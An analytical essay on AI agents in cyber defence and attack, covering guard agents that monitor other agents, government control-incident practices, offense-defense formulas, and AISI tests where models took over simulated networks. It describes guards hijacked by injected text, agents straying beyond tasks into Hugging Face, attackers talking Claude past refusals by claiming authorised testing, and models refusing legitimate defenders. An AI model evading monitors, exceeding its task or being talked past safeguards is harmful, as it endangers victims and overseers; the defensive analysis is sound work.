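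Gartner's forecasts deserve more caution than its advice. It estimates that companies spend less than 1 percent of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, and expects that share to reach 5 to 7 percent by 2028. It also predicts that by 2029 guardian agents will make about half of the older security systems that protect agents' activities unnecessary at more than 70 percent of companies. Gartner sells research on the market it named, and Microsoft advertises its place among the leaders in Gartner's rankings. If companies do retire the older systems, they may lose the checks that would still work when a guard agent fails.

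### What governments advise

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents go beyond their instructions. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, but companies that use agents can apply much of the advice.

Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies want agents to have no access to the monitoring tools or the logs. They suggest using several monitoring models that can check one another, ideally from different families. Hostile text can also mislead guard models, and the agencies advise treating everything an agent produces as a possible trap.

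The agencies also want operators to attack their own monitors, using both people and AI, before relying on them. But they would allow AI attackers only where straying outside the assigned task "could not result in harm to critical systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This limit matters for Microsoft's red agents, which look for ways into a company's real network. Red agents work for the defenders, but they could still stray from their task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. A cautious company would start its red agent on a copy of the payment system.

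The agencies define a "control incident" by whether anyone told the agent to act. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they count a prompt injection as an instruction, so the payment to the thief would fall outside the definition. A backdated account change could qualify if the finance agent made it because of a quirk of its training. A BeyondTrust expert, whose article Lebanon24 summarises, objected that investigators often don't know an agent's intent when an incident begins. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a list of actions. A guard deciding whether to stop a payment is in the same position, so it makes sense to base its authority on the action and leave intent for later.

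Ariel Parnes, who works for a security company, raised a different objection in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), arguing that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A company can't shut down somebody else's agents when they attack it, whatever authority it gives its own guards.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do, with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. For guard agents, this means deciding what they may do on the assumption that somebody will eventually fool them.

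### If the guard errs, is hijacked or is switched off

A company can compare designs by asking what would happen in each of these cases.

| The guard's authority | If it errs | If an attacker hijacks it | If it is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises alarms | Staff miss an attack or waste time | It stays silent, or floods staff with alarms | Nobody may notice |
| Holds single payments | A theft goes through, or an honest supplier waits | It approves everything or holds everything | Payments stop or go unchecked, depending on the default |
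| Restricts or stops agents | Honest work stops until somebody restores access | It stops honest agents and spares the attacker's | Bad agents keep their access |
| Changes records and permissions | A bad repair breaks something or opens a new gap | The attacker can give himself access | Known weaknesses stay open |
| None: a fixed limit does the work | The same wrong rule applies every time | There is no model to persuade, so the attacker needs a gap in the rule or the software | The limit disappears, unless the default is to refuse |

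Letting a guard agent change records and permissions adds the most danger, because a hijacked guard could then add a bank account or grant new rights. A company could therefore let its guard tighten restrictions by itself but require a person to loosen them. Microsoft's green agents go beyond tightening restrictions when they repair systems, but they can follow a similar rule if they only propose repairs and somebody else applies them. Forrester describes green agents that write software fixes and submit them to programmers for approval.

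Splitting the guard's job would also help. AWS warns against letting one component access sensitive data, communicate with the outside world and process untrusted content. A guard that reads invoices, consults the company's records and can contact outside services does all three. The company could separate these functions, much as CaMeL does, by having one model read the invoice and return only a risk score, and having ordinary software use the score to decide whether to place a hold.

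When a guard stops working, the company has to choose between halting the agents and letting them continue unwatched. The US agencies ask operators to write shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and to confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. For payments, halting is usually right because most suppliers can wait a day. In a hospital, stopping every agent could be worse than leaving them unwatched for an hour. Halting by default also lets attackers stop the company's work by disabling the guard. Companies that cap their spending on a guard with usage charges should find out what happens to it when the budget runs out.

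Robert Saul, who leads the AWS team that responds to customers' security incidents, advises companies to draw up a decision tree in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking their operations and what it would cost to do nothing (Saul, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) adds that an organisation that can't see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far too much. A guard agent with good records can therefore use its power more sparingly.

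CrowdStrike's outage suggests also limiting how much a guard can do at once. A company might let its guard stop ten agents an hour and require a person's approval to stop more, so that a faulty update couldn't halt everything in a few minutes. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and this guard would have stopped only ten before waiting for approval. A reasonable compromise is to set a higher limit for brief, reversible restrictions. The guard could cut the network connections of hundreds of agents for 15 minutes while someone looks at the evidence, but would need approval to delete their work or permanently revoke their credentials.

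Somebody also has to lift the restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the treasurer must lift those caused by all 1,000 false alarms, she will probably start doing it without looking, just as Anthropic's testers approved requests without looking. Restrictions on low-risk work could expire automatically, but a hold on a payment to a new bank account shouldn't, because an attacker could wait for it to end.

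## Does defence keep pace when both sides use agents?

Even if the company has a guard agent it can trust and has given it the right amount of authority, the attacker's agents will improve too, since they may run on the same models. If better models help attackers more than defenders, the company could lose more money every year even as its guard gets better.

Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several things, including how much damage attacks do and how strong the incentive to attack is. Here it means how often attacks succeed, given what each side invests.

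### What happens as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens to this balance when both sides increase their efforts. In one of their examples, an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is called a zero-day. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the software, *A* the number that the attacker has the effort to find, and *D* the number that the defender has the effort to find. The expected number of zero-days is

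S = min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes three times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27 |
| 33 | 22 | 66 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
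| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more zero-days. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly every flaw and the attacker has few left to use. Better tools have the same effect as more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated flaw-finding, other things being equal, to help attackers at first and defenders in the end.

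Attackers may not run out of zero-days for a long time. When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has nine zero-days and may need only one. The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If defenders use agents to write software, they have to find flaws faster than those agents create them.

Another assumption is that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps the defender, unlike overlap between two guards, which weakens a defence. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. If their discoveries are independent, the attacker ends up with 25 zero-days, but if the defender has also found 40 of the attacker's 50, the attacker has only 10.

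The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. Suppose instead that the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the number of flaws the attacker can use becomes

S = A × (1 − rD/N)

If a system has 100 flaws, both sides find them all and the defender repairs 80 percent, the attacker can still use 20. If the defender repairs half or less of the flaws it finds, and both sides make equal efforts, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both have found everything. So better tools for finding flaws might never favour the defender if repairs don't keep up.

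### Attacks that never run out

Software has a finite number of flaws, but an attacker can send any number of invoices. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missiles fired at a warship is closer to that case. If the ship divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* missiles, each interceptor stops its missile with probability *P*, and a missile that gets through hits with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

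S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Doubling both *A* and *D* leaves the exponent unchanged and doubles the number of hits. The defender would gain from growth only if it could fill the air with enough interceptors to leave no path open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted this was possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

Similarly, a guard that catches 90 percent of fraudulent invoices misses 10 out of 100. If the attacker's agent sends 1,000, the guard misses 100, even if the company buys enough computing to check them all. The company can do better by closing off a route of attack. Its rule of paying only accounts on file works equally well against 100 invoices and 1,000.

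### Advantages on each side

An attacker can choose where to strike and needs only one way in. Attackers also benefit from delay, because a repair protects nobody until users install it. Publishing the repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender who rushes a repair may break the system, as CrowdStrike did.

A defender can inspect its own code before anyone else sees it, and a software maker can repair a flaw once for all its customers. The defender also controls the systems under attack, so it can disconnect machines, move valuable data and watch for intruders. Getting in is often only the start of an attack, and each later step gives the defender another chance to notice, though noticing helps only if somebody responds in time. If attacks take 32 steps and the defender has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing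 each step, it will notice about 81 percent of attacks before they finish.

Many organisations don't use these advantages. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. The largest technology companies do, and their customers share some of the benefit. But those customers also run their own software and systems, which nobody else will inspect. The company with the finance agent might get a secure operating system from its supplier and still have a flaw in the payment program its staff wrote.

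### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The best-documented test of automated defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that found and repaired flaws in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results.

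In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent). DARPA's results page gives higher figures, 86 and 68 percent, which fit a total of 63 flaws rather than 70. Both detection rates are well above the 37 percent achieved in the semifinal a year earlier.

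The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 repairs for these, all in Java. They repaired none of the six real flaws in C, the language of much of the world's operating-system code. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* notes that one project's maintainers had found and fixed one of those six. The systems therefore repaired 61 percent of the real flaws they found, compared with about 80 percent of the planted ones. Both rates are above the one-half threshold in the extended formula, but they count every repair a system wrote, whether or not users installed it.

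DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per successful task, compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders who report flaws. But a task could be a demonstration of a flaw, a repair or a report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. One company wouldn't pay for seven teams' duplicated work, so its cost per repaired flaw would probably be between $152 and $8,300. Repairs took an average of 45 minutes to produce, but users may take weeks or months to install them.

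After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Each flaw found gives a maintainer more work. More than 30 open-source projects have joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check the findings, remove duplicates, reassess how serious each flaw is and help write the repairs, according to TestingCatalog. The programme would need engineers less if agents could reliably do all this.

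Repair is easier when the defender owns the system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI says it found and fixed several real problems. It could make the fixes itself, without persuading an outside maintainer or waiting for customers to update.

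### What attackers' agents have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on organisations abroad. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each operation. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The figures are Anthropic's own estimates, but the campaign is strong evidence that agents can save skilled attackers a great deal of labour.

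AISI's tests show how quickly the models have improved since then. AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take one over without help. The Decoder reports that taking over one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours.

| Simulated network | Model | Date reported | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
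| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Every completed run |

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Within weeks, a later version of the same model doubled the number of complete attacks. In separate tests of shorter tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three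 months earlier, the estimated doubling time had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which were small networks without active defences. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research zones, protected internal traffic and security software on each machine. AISI did not plant a route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had to gain administrator control of the research zone, which they did by running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'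 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may be its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

The test favoured the attackers in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' main protections for passwords was also off, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better scaffolding or a human partner could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security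 team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, he said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar progress in a test with real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

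Real attacks have been less inventive than these tests. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. In late November an attack disrupted the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI had enabled it. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham didn't explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the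 attack itself.

The NCSC's annual report, which covers the year to August 2026, also points to old weaknesses. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote-access services (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). An agent that finds new flaws in a company's software would do nothing about a stolen password or an update that nobody has installed.

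### Who counts as a defender

A model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and that it is still unclear how to influence the balance between the two. Developers have responded by restricting who may use their strongest cyber capabilities. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, OpenAI's ordinary models have filters that block most cybersecurity requests, and its Daybreak programme removes many of those filters for approved users.

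In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who can use it to find flaws, analyse malicious programs, respond to break-ins and test repairs. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, can find zero-days and combine them into working attacks, and that OpenAI designed it to refuse fewer risky requests. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

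These programmes require somebody to decide who is a defender, and attackers have a reason to pose as one. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were doing authorised tests. Checking an applicant's identity is more reliable than believing what a user types, but an approved company may still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but also more small companies and volunteers who can't easily prove what they do.

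Restrictions have hindered some legitimate defenders. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, turned to a Chinese open model after an American one refused to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's decision to offer a model that refuses less suggests it accepts the complaint. But we can't tell from reports of refusals how many flaws stayed open, or how many intruders stayed longer, because a model refused to help.

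The restrictions also help only for a limited time, because other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original safeguards. When AISI compared open models with the best closed ones in 2026, the open models were about four months behind on short tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks, according to The Decoder. In 2025, AISI had estimated the gap at six to ten months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

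### Three conclusions from the same record

OpenAI argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders should get the strongest tools first, "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". To reach more defenders, it has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security companies can build its models into products defenders already use, so a small company could benefit without applying for access itself.

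This view predicts that defenders will repair most of the serious flaws a new model can find before attackers get a comparable model. If it is right, the release of an open model as good as Astra should cause no large rise in successful attacks. That depends on how fast users install repairs. Suppose that half of the users who are still exposed install a repair every three months. Four months after the repair comes out, 40 percent are still exposed, and after six months 25 percent are. Defenders would also spend part of their head start finding the flaw and writing the repair. A head start of four to six months is therefore valuable for software that updates itself but much less so for a hospital's old machines.

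Others would spread defensive tools widely, as Buterin would with AI that runs on people's own devices. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems at once and planned to release the other three within weeks. The case for wide release is strongest where people need help but no approval programme will reach them, such as volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program. If this view is right, repairs will rise faster than attacks after a release, especially among organisations without privileged access. The calculation about similar tools supports it, since attackers and defenders with the same system should find many of the same flaws. But the benefit goes to organisations that run the system and install the repairs, while for the rest, a free tool for finding flaws mainly helps attackers.

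The remaining conclusion is that developers should slow down because defence needs time. AISI's experience with Zero Energy supports this, since five months of careful preparation didn't stop the new models from taking over the network. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August after finding how capable it was. People who favour slowing down predict that if new capabilities arrive less often, repairs will catch up and successful attacks will become rarer. In the slow-repair example, delaying attackers' access to a comparable model by another six months would reduce the share of exposed users from 25–40 percent to 6–10 percent.

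A slowdown at the leading companies would do little about existing abilities, since open models could still reach Astra's present level in 2027. It would mostly delay whatever comes after Astra, and only if competitors slowed down too. Organisations would also have to use the time to fix their systems. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames much of the present exposure on years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections. A company that has left its remote-access service unpatched for three years may well leave it for another six months. Such companies would probably benefit more from automatic updates and somebody to install them than from a longer delay or a better model for finding flaws.
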